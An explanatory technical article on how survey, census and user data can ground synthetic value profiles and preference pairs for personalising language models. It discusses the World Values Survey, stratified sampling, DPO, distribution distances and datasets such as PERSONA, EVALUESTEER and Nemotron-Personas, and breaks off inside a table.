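# Grounding synthetic value profiles in survey, census and real-user data

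## What value profiles are and which parts of them real data can supply

A value profile is a short text, or a set of scores, describing what a person considers important. Developers give it to a language model so that its answers reflect that person's priorities. They often put it in the system message, the instructions that come before a conversation and set how the model should behave. People disagree about what a good answer is, so a model with one averaged set of preferences will suit some of them badly, but retraining a model for every user is too expensive. Developers therefore train one model on many profiles and hope that it will also follow profiles it wasn't trained on.

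Training of this kind can take hundreds of thousands of profiles, each with example responses. A language model, called the generator, writes most of the profiles and responses. Grounding a synthetic profile means using data about real people to set some part of it, instead of leaving that part to the generator.

### A profile and its training example

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, generated a training dataset from answers to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. One of their records goes back to a Brazilian woman in her fifties with lower secondary education, from a city of between 100,000 and 500,000 people. The record has no system message, but a profile that would fit it could run as follows (the wording is an illustration):

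> The user puts a secure job and a stable family life first. She is wary of unofficial protest and prefers to take complaints through official channels. Give advice that fits these priorities.

In the user prompt, a factory worker says her coworkers are talking about an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month. She is afraid of losing her job and asks what to do. The preferred response is advice to stay out of the strike and report the danger to human resources or a government safety agency, anonymously if possible. The rejected response is an argument for striking, on the grounds that management can't fire everyone and that continuing to work in an unsafe factory is the larger risk.

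Neither answer is bad. For a worker with the opposite priorities, a developer could keep both texts and swap the labels, so the example teaches about values rather than quality.

Only part of this example is real, though. A real woman gave the survey answers, and the survey data also included her age, sex, schooling and the size of her city. A generator invented the strike, the accidents and both responses. She never saw the responses, so the generator inferred from her survey answers which one she would choose.

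### Data with no respondent behind them

Developers built two collections in 2024 without any respondents. Ge, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas*, built PersonaHub by giving a model pieces of web text and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. Each persona is a sentence or two the model wrote about an imagined person. Some people leave few traces on the web, so the researchers also asked who has a close relationship with each persona (a nurse at a children's hospital leads to a child, for example) and repeated that step six times. After removing near-duplicates, they had 1,015,863,523 personas, of which they initially released 200,000.

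PersonaHub was built to bring variety to training material such as mathematics problems, and it has plenty. However large it gets, though, it is flawed as a sample of humanity. Removing near-duplicates leaves one copy of a common type and one copy of a rare type, so the pool holds almost no information about how many people of each kind exist.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, generated the values too. They took 65,653 user instructions from existing datasets and wrote 107 seed values by hand, grouped under style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo produced three sets of four values, turned each set into a system message, and wrote a response to match. For example, a request for a Python function that finds the longer of two strings comes with a system message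 describing a mentor who puts code first, assumes basic programming knowledge, offers several solutions and respects a code of ethics. The researchers used a response that GPT-4 Turbo had written for the same instruction under a different system message as the rejected response. They trained a family of small models called Janus on the resulting dataset, the Multifaceted Collection, which contains about 197,000 system messages with responses.

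This work uses "value" narrowly to mean a quality that a response should have, such as brevity or a friendly tone. No real person had to hold these values. The prompt for writing system messages describes the preferences as made by humans, although GPT-4 Turbo had produced them in the previous step. When the generator could propose preferences freely, it sometimes produced irrelevant ones, in one case a preference about nutritional benefits for a mathematics problem that involved apples.

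Human judges preferred the main Janus model's response to Mistral 7B Instruct's, or rated both as good, in 75.2 per cent of comparisons, which is decent evidence that Janus follows a written profile. But the judges were Korean undergraduates working from model-written scoring guides, so the test doesn't measure whether real users would ask for such profiles.

Newer pools are larger and more mixed in origin. *Demand-Side Measurement for Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a paper on simulated buyers, still classes PersonaHub and two newer collections of about a million personas each as synthetic. *MatrAIx* (2026) describes 8.3 billion records in a common format. Its developers sampled some from statistical distributions and extracted others from biographies, reviews, surveys and self-reports that people had agreed to share. For pools like these, asking whether a dataset is "grounded" is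 useful only if the reader specifies which part.

### The three parts that real data can fix

Real data can determine who is in the pool, what each person values, and which responses that person would prefer. A developer can ground any one of these in real data and have the generator produce the rest.

The makeup of the pool is a set of shares, and it matters whether the data give them as marginal or joint distributions. A marginal distribution shows how one attribute is spread over a population, such as the share of people in each age group. A joint distribution shows how combinations of attributes are spread, such as the share who are under 40 and hold a degree. Marginals don't determine the joint distribution. If half of a population is under 40 and 40 per cent hold a degree, the share with both could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent. It is 20 per cent only if age and education are unrelated,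 which they rarely are.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* that census data mostly come as marginals. A developer who draws each attribute separately can end up with a person who earns $500,000 a year and can't afford health insurance, so Li and colleagues started from published joint tables for attributes such as age, sex, race and state.

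Those tables don't cover values. Li and colleagues note that large public datasets often omit lifestyle preferences and beliefs, for privacy reasons or because they are hard to measure. Their pipeline uses a language model to add whatever is missing. One of their sample personas is a 27-year-old data analyst in Manhattan who is an atheist and a Democrat, practises Mandarin and taps his feet when he concentrates. A developer can use census tables to check how common his age, sex and race are in his state, but not his politics or habits. To learn what people value, a developer needs survey answers or people's own statements.

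Preferred responses are the hardest part to ground because people have to look at responses and choose among them. PRISM, with participants from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with 3,500 annotators in five countries, record such choices.

Other sources fall somewhere in between. *Synthia* (2025) describes personas built from open social media posts. Real people wrote these posts, but the posts contain no judgments of any model's responses. Backstories are written accounts of a person's life. Chat logs record what users asked a model and how they reacted, and deployed system prompts are the instructions that businesses and users have given to a model in use.

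| Source | Who is in the pool | What each person values | Which responses they would prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census tables, and microdata (one row per respondent) | Yes | No | No |
| Value surveys | Yes, if the sample is representative | Yes, on the questions in the survey | No |
| Backstories | Only after matching to a population | In part | No |
| Participants' ratings and stated preferences | Only those who took part | Yes | Yes |
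| Social media posts | Only those who post | By inference | No |
| Chat logs | Only users of that service | By inference | By inference, from their reactions |
| Deployed system prompts | No | Only what the writer asked for | No |

No row has a plain "yes" in every column, which is the practical reason for combining sources.

### Preference pairs and DPO

A preference pair is a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, like the two pieces of advice about the strike. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs, using a simple loss function instead of reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the derivation.

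Let *r*(*x*, *y*) be a reward, a score for how good response *y* is to prompt *x*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a person preferring *y*<sub>w</sub> to *y*<sub>l</sub> depends only on the difference between their rewards, passed through the logistic function σ, which turns any number into a probability. Now suppose that training should raise the reward without letting the model drift far from a reference model, normally the model as it stood before this training. The best possible model then has the form

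$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities sum to one and β sets how tightly the reference holds. Solving for the reward gives β log(π\*/π<sub>ref</sub>) plus a term in *Z*(*x*). That extra term depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains only probabilities a developer can compute:

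$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Before training, the model is identical to the reference model, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls to 0.63 when β is 0.1. DPO does not need a separate reward model.

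The value profile has to be part of *x* if the model is to learn to follow it. Training with the profile in the system message ties the choice of response to the profile, whereas training on the same pairs without it shifts the model's default behaviour for everyone. Agarwal and colleagues left the profile out and trained a separate version of their model for each country. The formula also has no term for where the labels came from, so a preference that a generator inferred has the same weight as one that a person expressed.

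### Following one profile and matching a population

A developer may want a model that can take on one person's perspective when given that person's profile, or a model whose answers are distributed like a population's. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the first aim steerable pluralism and the second distributional pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalisation under steerable pluralism. It lists OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, two sets of survey questions with real people's answers, as widely used tests of distributional pluralism.

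The two aims need separate tests because a model can pass one and fail the other. Suppose a population splits evenly on a yes-or-no question. A model that ignores its profile and answers at random will match that split, but will agree with any given person only half the time. A model that follows every profile faithfully will still get the population wrong if the pool of profiles is unrepresentative. A steerability test therefore compares the model's answer under each profile with what the person behind that profile said or chose, while a distributional test compares the share of each answer among the model's responses with its share among real people. Both tests require the developer to choose which people serve as the standard, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes an aggregate population, a country or region, and a subgroup.

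Janus handles value profiles well, but its answers were less similar to real people's than those of the base model it was trained from. Lee and colleagues, who trained Janus, compared its answer probabilities on GlobalOpinionQA and a personality inventory with human answers from the United States and Japan. Janus lost about half as much similarity as Mistral's own instruction-tuned version. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that their method can help calibrate models to diverse individuals. A more cautious reading is that their method reduced similarity less than ordinary instruction tuning did.

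### Measuring the gap between two distributions

Comparing averages is not enough for a distributional test. On a question with four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (4), real respondents might split 10/40/40/10 per cent and synthetic respondents 0/50/50/0. Both groups average 2.5, but no synthetic respondent strongly agrees or strongly disagrees.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares. Each of the four answers is off by 10 points, so the sum is 40 and the distance is 20 points. This is also the largest possible gap between the real and synthetic shares for any group of answers. The two extreme answers together show this gap, since 20 per cent of the real respondents chose one of them and none of the synthetic ones did.

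Wasserstein distance also accounts for how far the answers have moved. It is the least that answers must move along the scale, averaged over all respondents, to turn one distribution into the other. Here 10 per cent of respondents move one step up from the bottom and 10 per cent move one step down from the top, so the distance is 0.2 of a scale step.

The two measures can rank errors differently. Suppose the synthetic answers were 20/40/40/0 instead, with all the strong agreement turned into strong disagreement. The total variation distance would halve to 10 points, but the Wasserstein distance would rise to 0.3, because a tenth of the respondents would have moved from one end of the scale to the other. Total variation therefore suits categories with no natural order, such as regions or household types, and Wasserstein suits rating scales.

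A small Wasserstein distance can make a model look better than it is. Li and colleagues report one minus the distance as an alignment score, where 1 is perfect. Rescaling the four-point scale to run from 0 to 1 shrinks the original gap of 0.2 steps to 0.067, so the synthetic population scores 0.93 even though nobody in it feels strongly about anything.

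## Turning survey answers into value profiles

Value surveys are the usual starting point for grounding, because each record contains both a person's background and their answers about religion, family, politics and work. The hard part is converting a record into a value profile, because the record is a string of numbers and the people who wrote the questions didn't have AI in mind.

### The World Values Survey and the joint file

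The World Values Survey (WVS) has run since 1981. Its interviewers normally question people face to face at home. According to WVS Indonesia, one of the national teams, each sample should cover at least 95 per cent of a country's population. The European Values Study (EVS) does similar work in Europe, and the two have coordinated their fieldwork since 2017. Each keeps its own questionnaire, but they share a core set of questions.

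The joint file contains only that core, so it has more respondents and fewer variables than either survey alone. The European Values Study gives these figures:

| | EVS | WVS | Joint file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | 2017–2021 | 2017–2022 | 2017–2022 |
| Countries and territories | 36 | 66 | 92 |
| Respondents | 59,438 | 97,220 | 156,658 |
| Variables | 474 | 613 | 231 |

Ten countries, including Germany, Great Britain and Russia, ran both surveys, so the 36 and 66 countries add up to more than 92. The stated dates are also slightly off, because a final WVS update in April 2024 added Indian data from 2023, according to the European Values Study. A developer needs the joint file for wide European coverage, but the WVS alone is better for detailed profiles because the joint file drops more than half of the WVS variables.

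Sampling quality varies. According to the archive record for the joint EVS/WVS file, a central methods group reviewed each EVS country's sample design before fieldwork began, while WVS procedures differ from country to country. Guidance in the survey catalogue of the IHSN, an international network for household surveys, allows for both full probability samples, in which interviewers may not replace a person they fail to interview, and quota samples, in which they look for a set number of people of each type.

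Survey weights correct for uneven sampling. If young men make up 10 per cent of a sample but 15 per cent of adults, each of them gets a weight of 1.5. To calculate national shares, developers should add up respondents' weights instead of counting respondents, and to build a profile pool, they should draw respondents in proportion to their weights. They must still decide how much each country should count, because sample sizes have little to do with population.

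The next wave is still under way. The Center for Political Studies' *WVS World Values Survey* page gives January 2024 as the start of wave 8 and 2026 as its planned end. *Tracking the Pulse of the People* (Alexander, 2022), a project page with a later final report, has the wave running until the end of 2028. That project paid for the South African survey, in which interviewers questioned 4,000 people, roughly three times the usual national sample, in seven languages between October and December 2024. According to the European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline, the first country in the European round began fieldwork in December 2025 and others were to follow during 2026. The 2017–2022 file remains the latest complete one until both rounds finish.

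### The Inglehart-Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced many of these answers to two dimensions and plotted countries on them. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. People at the traditional end give more weight to God, obedience, national pride and authority. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. People at the survival end put economic and physical security first, while those at the self-expression end care more about quality of life, tolerance and having a say in decisions.

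A person's answers to ten survey items determine their position on the map. The first five items cover the importance of God, the qualities children should learn, abortion, national pride and respect for authority. The other five cover well-being, homosexuality, signing petitions, trust in other people and whether the country should prioritize security or self-expression.

*EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built on these ten items, cites a finding that the two dimensions explain 70 to 75 per cent of the variance between countries. The figure describes country averages. Two people on the same street can be in opposite corners of the map, so a developer shouldn't infer a person's position from their country.

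Ghate and colleagues also placed about 94,000 individual respondents in the four quadrants:

| | Survival | Self-expression |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 41.0% | 12.8% |
| Secular-rational | 17.2% | 29.0% |

The two dimensions are correlated among individuals, although they are described as orthogonal, or independent of each other. Of all respondents, 53.8 per cent are traditional and 58.2 per cent lean towards survival. If the dimensions were unrelated, about 31 per cent would be both, but the actual share is 41 per cent. A developer who draws the two scores separately will produce too few traditional people who put security first, and too many of the rarer combinations.

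### From answers to statements or scores

The first decision is which questions to use. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, cut the WVS down to 101 questions that make sense on their own and in any country. They dropped questions about national parties, local institutions, and the respondent's neighbourhood, health or happiness. They also removed near-duplicates but kept controversial topics. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, kept only questions with a clear "for" and "against". Both teams were choosing questions to put to models. Questions used to build a profile must also have answers that express a value. This excludes asking whether someone has been burgled, although a burglary may well shape what that person values.

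Some respondents say "don't know" or refuse to answer. Wedgwood and colleagues left such answers out before calculating each country's shares. The equivalent in a single person's profile is to leave out the line. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, did this with missing demographic details instead of guessing them. If a generator fills the gap, nobody can tell the invented line from the real ones. Leaving gaps also has a drawback, since people who refuse a question about homosexuality, for example, probably don't hold the same views as those who answer it.

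Scales often run in opposite directions. On one question a high number may mean strong agreement, and on the next strong disagreement. A developer can put every answer *x* on a common scale from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{x - x_{\min}}{x_{\max} - x_{\min}}$$

and then use 1 − *s* wherever a high number means less of the value. Take a statement with four possible answers, from 1 for "strongly agree" to 4 for "strongly disagree". An answer of 2 gives *s* = 0.33, which becomes 0.67 after the flip. If the developer forgets to flip it, a mild supporter becomes a mild opponent, and the finished profile will read perfectly well.

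Some WVS questions come in batteries of related items, such as eleven qualities that children might learn, nine kinds of neighbour and eight effects of immigration. Wedgwood and colleagues scored each item separately and then averaged the scores within each battery, so that the battery counted as one question. Without a step like this, a profile will contain much more about neighbours than about God, simply because the survey has more questions about neighbours.

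The developer also has to choose whether to build profiles from individual respondents or country averages. Rystrøm and colleagues represented each country by the weighted share of people in favour of each topic. These shares are a sensible target for testing whether a model's answers match a population, but they don't describe an individual because they don't show which answers go together in one person.

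CultureLLM (2024) started with 50 World Values Survey questions, used GPT-4 to reword them into many more with the same meaning, attached each culture's average answer, and fine-tuned models on the result. The method is inexpensive and doesn't need individual records. But the reworded questions add no data from more people, and everyone in a culture is given the same answer. Respondent-level grounding, which Agarwal and colleagues also used for PLURAL, keeps the combinations of values that real people hold, including unusual ones.

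Finally, the answers need a format. Ghate and colleagues used a template from an earlier dataset to turn each one into a first-person sentence, such as "God is not important in my life". Sentences are easy for a model to read and close to what a user might write, but this template keeps the direction of an answer and loses much of its strength. One sentence in their example merges two different answers by describing the respondent's family as having "often or sometimes" gone without enough food. Scores keep such answers separate, but each scale has to be explained to the model.

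### One respondent's row

Ghate and colleagues present one real respondent's answers in well over a hundred sentences. The table shows how a developer might shorten part of that record.

| The respondent's answers | Treatment |
|---|---|
| God is not important; politics is important | Keep |
| Order is the country's most important goal, and strong defence comes first on a second list of goals | Keep |
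| Freedom matters more than equality, but incomes should be more equal | Keep both |
| Children should learn independence, imagination, tolerance, thrift and perseverance | Merge into one line |
| Confidence in 21 institutions, from the police to the World Bank | Merge into one line |
| Agreement with all eight statements about the effects of immigration | Leave out as unreliable |
| Unwilling to have any of nine groups as neighbours, including people of a different race | Leave out as a matter of policy |
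| Has gone without food and medicine; has been a victim of crime | Leave out, as these are experiences |

The finished profile could then read (again, the wording is an illustration):

> Religion is not important to this user, but politics is. They think the country's top goals should be public order and a strong defence. They value freedom above equality, though they would like incomes to be more equal. They generally trust public institutions. They think children should learn independence, tolerance, thrift and perseverance.

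A generator prompted for a secular person who cares about freedom might well have left out order and defence, and the wish for more equal incomes. Respondent-level data are useful mainly for supplying unexpected combinations like this.

Four of the eight immigration statements are favourable (immigrants fill jobs, for instance) and four are unfavourable (immigration increases crime). A person can consistently believe all eight, but a tired or obliging respondent may also agree with everything, and a developer can't tell the two apart from these answers. The way Ghate and colleagues chose respondents may make this problem more common, because within each category of values they picked the person whose answers varied most, and answers can vary because the person's views are complicated or because they answered carelessly.

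The answers about neighbours may be sincere, but converting them literally would train a model to prefer responses that agree with racial exclusion. Developers can use grounding data to learn what people think, but not to decide which of those opinions a model should adapt to. They have to make that choice openly and apply it to every profile in the same way.

### How well reward models use a full profile

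EVALUESTEER tests whether a reward model can pick the response that suits a particular user when it has that user's profile. Reward models score responses or pick the better of two, and developers use them to train other models.

Ghate and colleagues began with 18 combinations of values, such as "religious and materialist", and chose one real respondent for each. They then invented 16 style profiles by combining four either-or preferences: long or short answers, difficult or easy language, a confident or tentative tone, and a warm or cold tone. Pairing each respondent's values with each invented style gives 288 users.

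The test covers 24 survey questions, including the ten map items. For each one, the researchers found a related question that a real person had asked a chatbot in PRISM. GPT-4o wrote two answers reflecting opposite positions, then rewrote them in the different styles. Three annotators from the research team checked 200 of these texts, and 98.6 per cent of their ratings were "acceptable". Each pairing of a user with a question yields 24 comparisons, for a total of 165,888.

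The best model chose correctly 42 per cent of the time with no information about the user, a little worse than a coin toss. Its accuracy rose to about 75 per cent with the full profile, which contains around 200 statements about values and four about style, and to above 99 per cent with only the relevant statements.

The near-perfect accuracy with only the relevant statements is partly a result of selection, because Ghate and colleagues kept a conversation only if GPT-4.1 chose correctly under that condition. The drop to 75 per cent with the full profile is still informative. The full profile contained the same relevant statements, so the models either failed to find them or gave them too little weight. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the choice raised GPT-4.1-Mini's accuracy by 5 to 6 points when the profile contained values, but had no effect on two of the other three models that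 could be asked to do this.

The six models also tended to favour style over values. In some comparisons, one response matched only the user's values and the other matched only their preferred style. When the prompt didn't say which mattered more, the models favoured style by an average margin of about 33 points. They still favoured style when Ghate and colleagues reran the comparison with four statements of each kind, so the preference wasn't due only to the original imbalance of four style statements to some 200 value statements.

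All six were small or inexpensive models from 2024 and 2025, and stronger models may be better at finding the relevant line. The test also covers only choosing between two responses, not writing one. Even so, the result is a reason not to paste a whole survey record into a system message. A developer can select the relevant lines for each conversation, or train the model on profiles with irrelevant lines so that it learns to ignore them.

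### Profiles that contain only demographics

Many profiles give an age, a sex, a country and an occupation, and leave the model to infer the values. Two studies from 2026 tested this approach, and neither gives it much support.

Taday Morocho and colleagues selected 31 questions and about 2,350 respondents from the WVS records for the United States. They asked two models to answer each question as each respondent would, for a total of more than 70,000 cases. One version of the prompt described the respondent by up to eight attributes: gender, age, education, employment status, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity. The other gave no description. They measured the share of answers that exactly matched the real person's.

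| | No description | Eight attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.370 | 0.366 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.391 | 0.398 |

Guessing at random would score 0.273. Neither difference between the columns is statistically significant. A second measure, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell slightly for Llama and didn't change for Qwen. Results for most questions barely changed, but a few changed a lot. The largest changes tended to be in small groups, where the estimates are least certain.

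These models are small, and one dates from 2023, so their failure is weak evidence of what the best current systems can infer. Taday Morocho and colleagues also took only one answer per prompt and ignored the survey weights. But no model could reliably infer one person's answer from eight attributes, because people with the same age, income and religion disagree with each other.

Wedgwood and colleagues tested stronger models with a simpler cue, the person's country. They put their 101 questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B in 13 pairings of language and country. One prompt asked the question in the local language. A second added that the user was from the country, a third told the model to answer as if it were from there, and a fourth asked it to predict how someone from there would answer.

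For each question, they measured the distance between the model's answer and the country's real distribution of answers, using Wasserstein distance for ordered answers and total variation distance for the rest. They then subtracted this distance from the distance for the model's plain English answer. A positive result means the prompt moved the model closer to the country's real answers.

| | Language only | User's country | Role play | Prediction |
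|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Prediction worked best for three of the four models. Gemini's lead over GPT-5.4 is doubtful because Gemini gave usable answers to only 79 per cent of the prediction prompts, compared with nearly 97 per cent for GPT-5.4.

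The gains look small next to the distances. The best prompt reduced GPT-5.4's distance from the human answers from 0.343 to 0.270. Part of the remaining distance is unavoidable because Wedgwood and colleagues compared a single answer with a whole population's. If a country splits 10/40/40/10 on a four-point question, even the best single answer is 0.23 away, so 0.270 may be closer to the minimum possible than it seems.

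The models did well on religion, where differences between countries are widely known, and badly on trust in institutions and on democracy. Gains were large for Jordan, Egypt, India and China but small for Great Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's answers for all three of the latter moved further from the real ones. One would expect this pattern if the models encode a country's broad reputation but not much about the people in it.

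A demographic profile in a system message most resembles the second prompt, which only states the user's country. This prompt was the weakest of the three country prompts for every model. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious a model should change its answer in this case, since a user who mentions where they live hasn't asked for local opinions.

Both studies support taking a profile's value statements from the survey answers, because a generator that has to infer them from demographics will rely on the associations it has already learned about the group. They don't show that value profiles fail, since neither study gave a model the respondent's own values.

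### What survey answers leave out

Survey answers become outdated. As of October 2026, the earliest interviews in the joint file are about nine years old, and most took place before the pandemic's effects had played out. Views about God probably change more slowly than confidence in a government that may since have left office, so a developer can reduce this problem by choosing questions whose answers change slowly.

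Questions can also mean different things in different places. Rystrøm and colleagues mention that some scholars doubt whether answers are comparable across countries. For example, two people may both call democracy a good way to govern, while only one of them thinks that obeying rulers is an essential part of it. The WVS has questions about both, so a developer can put the two answers side by side in the profile, but most concepts have no such second question.

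Response styles, such as agreeing with most statements or preferring the ends or the middle of a scale, are harder to spot. One remedy is to subtract each respondent's average within a battery from each of their answers, which leaves only how much more or less they favour each item than the rest. For the respondent who agreed with all eight immigration statements, only differences in how strongly they agreed would remain. If styles differ between countries, the same subtraction can be done by country, but that also removes real differences in values, which can't be cleanly separated from style using the answers alone.

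The largest gap is between holding an opinion and wanting an AI to share it. One EVALUESTEER case pairs the question "Should I believe in God?" with the respondent from the worked example, for whom God is not important. The benchmark marks the response that gives room to secular sources of meaning as correct and the one that dwells on the comforts of faith as wrong. That is a reasonable guess, but somebody who isn't religious and asks this question may want to hear the best case for belief, or may not want to be steered either way. Ghate and colleagues accept that people's preferences depend on context and sometimes conflict with their stated values.

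More careful conversion cannot close this gap, because the survey had no questions about how a chatbot should talk to people. Almost all of the interviews took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when few respondents would have had any view on this.

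## Sampling a population from census data

A national value survey has perhaps 1,500 respondents, which is too few to show how many people of each age live in each region. A census counts nearly everyone, so developers use census data to decide how many profiles of each kind of person a pool should contain. They use other sources to determine what those people value.

### What census offices publish

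Most census tables give totals for one attribute at a time. Census offices also publish some cross-tabulations, which count people with a combination of attributes, such as women in their thirties in Seoul. These tables rarely combine more than a handful of attributes, because each extra attribute multiplies the number of cells, and a cell with only a few people could identify someone.

A public-use microdata sample has one row per person, without names. The US version comes from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau runs every year. Each row preserves one real person's combination of attributes, so a developer who copies whole rows gets realistic combinations without having to model them. *Vivarium Census PRL Simulated Data*, Vivarium Research's design for a simulated US population, starts this way, taking each person's age, sex, race, state, household and relationship to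 the rest of the household from the 2016–2020 files. Because the rows are so detailed, the files give location only down to fairly large areas.

None of these products covers values or opinions. A few censuses record religious affiliation, but that doesn't show how much God matters to someone.

### Drawing the sample

A developer starts by defining the population, which is less obvious than it sounds. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, compare three official counts of South Korean adults from autumn 2024:

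| Source | Koreans living abroad | Foreign residents | People aged 19 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident register | Included | Left out | 43.9 million |
| Census, all residents | Left out | Included | 44.6 million |
| Census, Korean nationals | Left out | Left out | 42.6 million |

Korean election pollsters use the register. For a chatbot that anyone in the country may use, the census of all residents is better because it includes about 1.9 million foreign adults.

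The developer then picks a table, preferably the latest one available when the pool will be in use, and records its date. The developer next chooses the strata, the groups whose sizes in the sample are fixed in advance. Song and Hong's comparison uses two sexes, six age groups and 17 provinces, or 204 cells, which would also work as strata. Ideally, the strata are based on attributes on which opinions differ, as long as a published table covers the combinations of those attributes.

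In a stratified draw, each stratum gets its share of the pool, so a stratum with 3 per cent of adults gets 300 of 10,000 profiles. A plain random draw from the same table is less accurate. Song and Hong simulated random draws of a million records and found an average total variation distance of 0.51 points from the table. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a random draw of 10,000 would be about 5 points off. A stratified draw of that size has only rounding error, about half a point at most.

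Sampling each group in proportion to its share of the population works well when the profiles need to represent that population, for instance in a test of whether a model's answers are distributed like a country's. It works less well for training. A group with 2 per cent of the population would get 200 of 10,000 profiles, leaving the model few examples of how to follow them. If the aim is a model that can follow any profile, the developer can oversample the group, for example by giving it 1,000 profiles and everyone else 9,000.

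To calculate population figures from the oversampled pool, the developer needs the same kind of weights as for an uneven survey sample. Profiles from the small group get a weight of 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, and the others get 0.98/0.90 = 1.09. Unequal weights cost some precision. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would be as precise:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

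Here it is about 9,300, a loss of 7 per cent. In return, if the profiles behave like a random sample, the margin of error for a percentage within the small group falls from about 7 percentage points to about 3. These weights are for reporting results only, because applying them in training would undo the oversampling.

Finally, the developer compares the finished pool with the table again, because later processing may have changed the pool's makeup. According to *NeMo Data Designer* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its software for synthetic data, quality filters can remove rare or difficult cases and skew a balanced dataset. Checking the rejected records as well as the accepted ones will show whether this has happened. The developer can build simple rules, such as a minimum age for holding a degree, into the draw instead of generating profiles and discarding those that break them.

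### PERSONA

Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, built an early pool of this kind, with 1,586 imagined US residents, to test whether models can adapt to different users. They worked in four steps:

1. They drew some attributes from American Community Survey microdata, choosing ones that couldn't easily contradict each other.
2. GPT-4 checked the resulting profiles for contradictions, which removed about 8.5 per cent of them.
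3. They added scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), using published probabilities. They took core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had put together by hand.
4. GPT-4 wrote the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle.

The GPT-4 check may introduce bias by rejecting real but unusual people. A complete row of microdata describes a real person, so apart from recording errors, contradictions should arise only when a developer combines attributes from different sources. For value profiles, the third step matters more, because the core values came from the researchers' own list rather than from census data.

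To create preference pairs, Castricato and colleagues took 8,011 questions from PRISM and kept the 3,868 that were long enough and that GPT-4 considered controversial. They matched questions with personas at random, so that a model couldn't learn to link a topic with the people who ask about it most. GPT-4 answered each question without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The rewrite became the preferred response and the original the rejected one. Each persona has 200 pairs, for a total of 317,200, half for training and half for testing.

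When GPT-4 played the persona and judged the pairs, it chose the rewrite 96 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence, since GPT-4 had also written both answers. In a separate check, 80 people each role-played one of 20 personas. GPT-4's agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. Because these people were also acting out a profile, the result suggests that people and GPT-4 read a profile in similar ways, but not that a real person with those attributes would make the same choices.

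The published version of *PERSONA* (2025) also compares ways of giving a model the profile. Models did best when they first summarised the parts of the persona relevant to the question, which fits the EVALUESTEER result on irrelevant lines. Age, which census data can ground well, was among the details the summaries left out most often.

The personas are still in use. *Personagram* (2026), a study of product design, used them as prompts for ideas, although it gives their number as 1,000.

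### Nemotron-Personas

NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas collection is much larger and still growing. Meyer and Corneil, in *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, describe a pipeline with the same four stages for every country:

1. The software draws a score for each Big Five trait, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. It converts each score into one of five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and attaches a written description of that level.
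2. A probabilistic graphical model draws the demographic attributes, including age, education, occupation, marital status and location. Such a model stores how likely each value of an attribute is, given certain other attributes. It might hold the share of people with a degree for each age group and region, for example.
3. A language model writes a cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies to fit the results of the first two stages.
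4. A second call to a language model turns all this into short descriptions of the person in different roles, such as professional, traveller or patient.

For the US set, the demographic model contains selected joint distributions from Census Bureau tables, plus data on name frequency. NVIDIA also tried a language model without this stage, but it failed to reproduce even the age distribution, according to *NeMo Data Designer*.

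The demographic model preserves only the relationships its builders put into it. According to the documentation for the Korean set, sex, income, education and field of study each affect occupation independently. Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, found large errors in combinations that involve occupation.

As of August 2026 the collection has ten national sets in 15 language or script editions. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* page gives these sizes:

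| Country | Records | Personas, as NVIDIA counts them |
|---|---|---|
| India | 3 million | 21 million |
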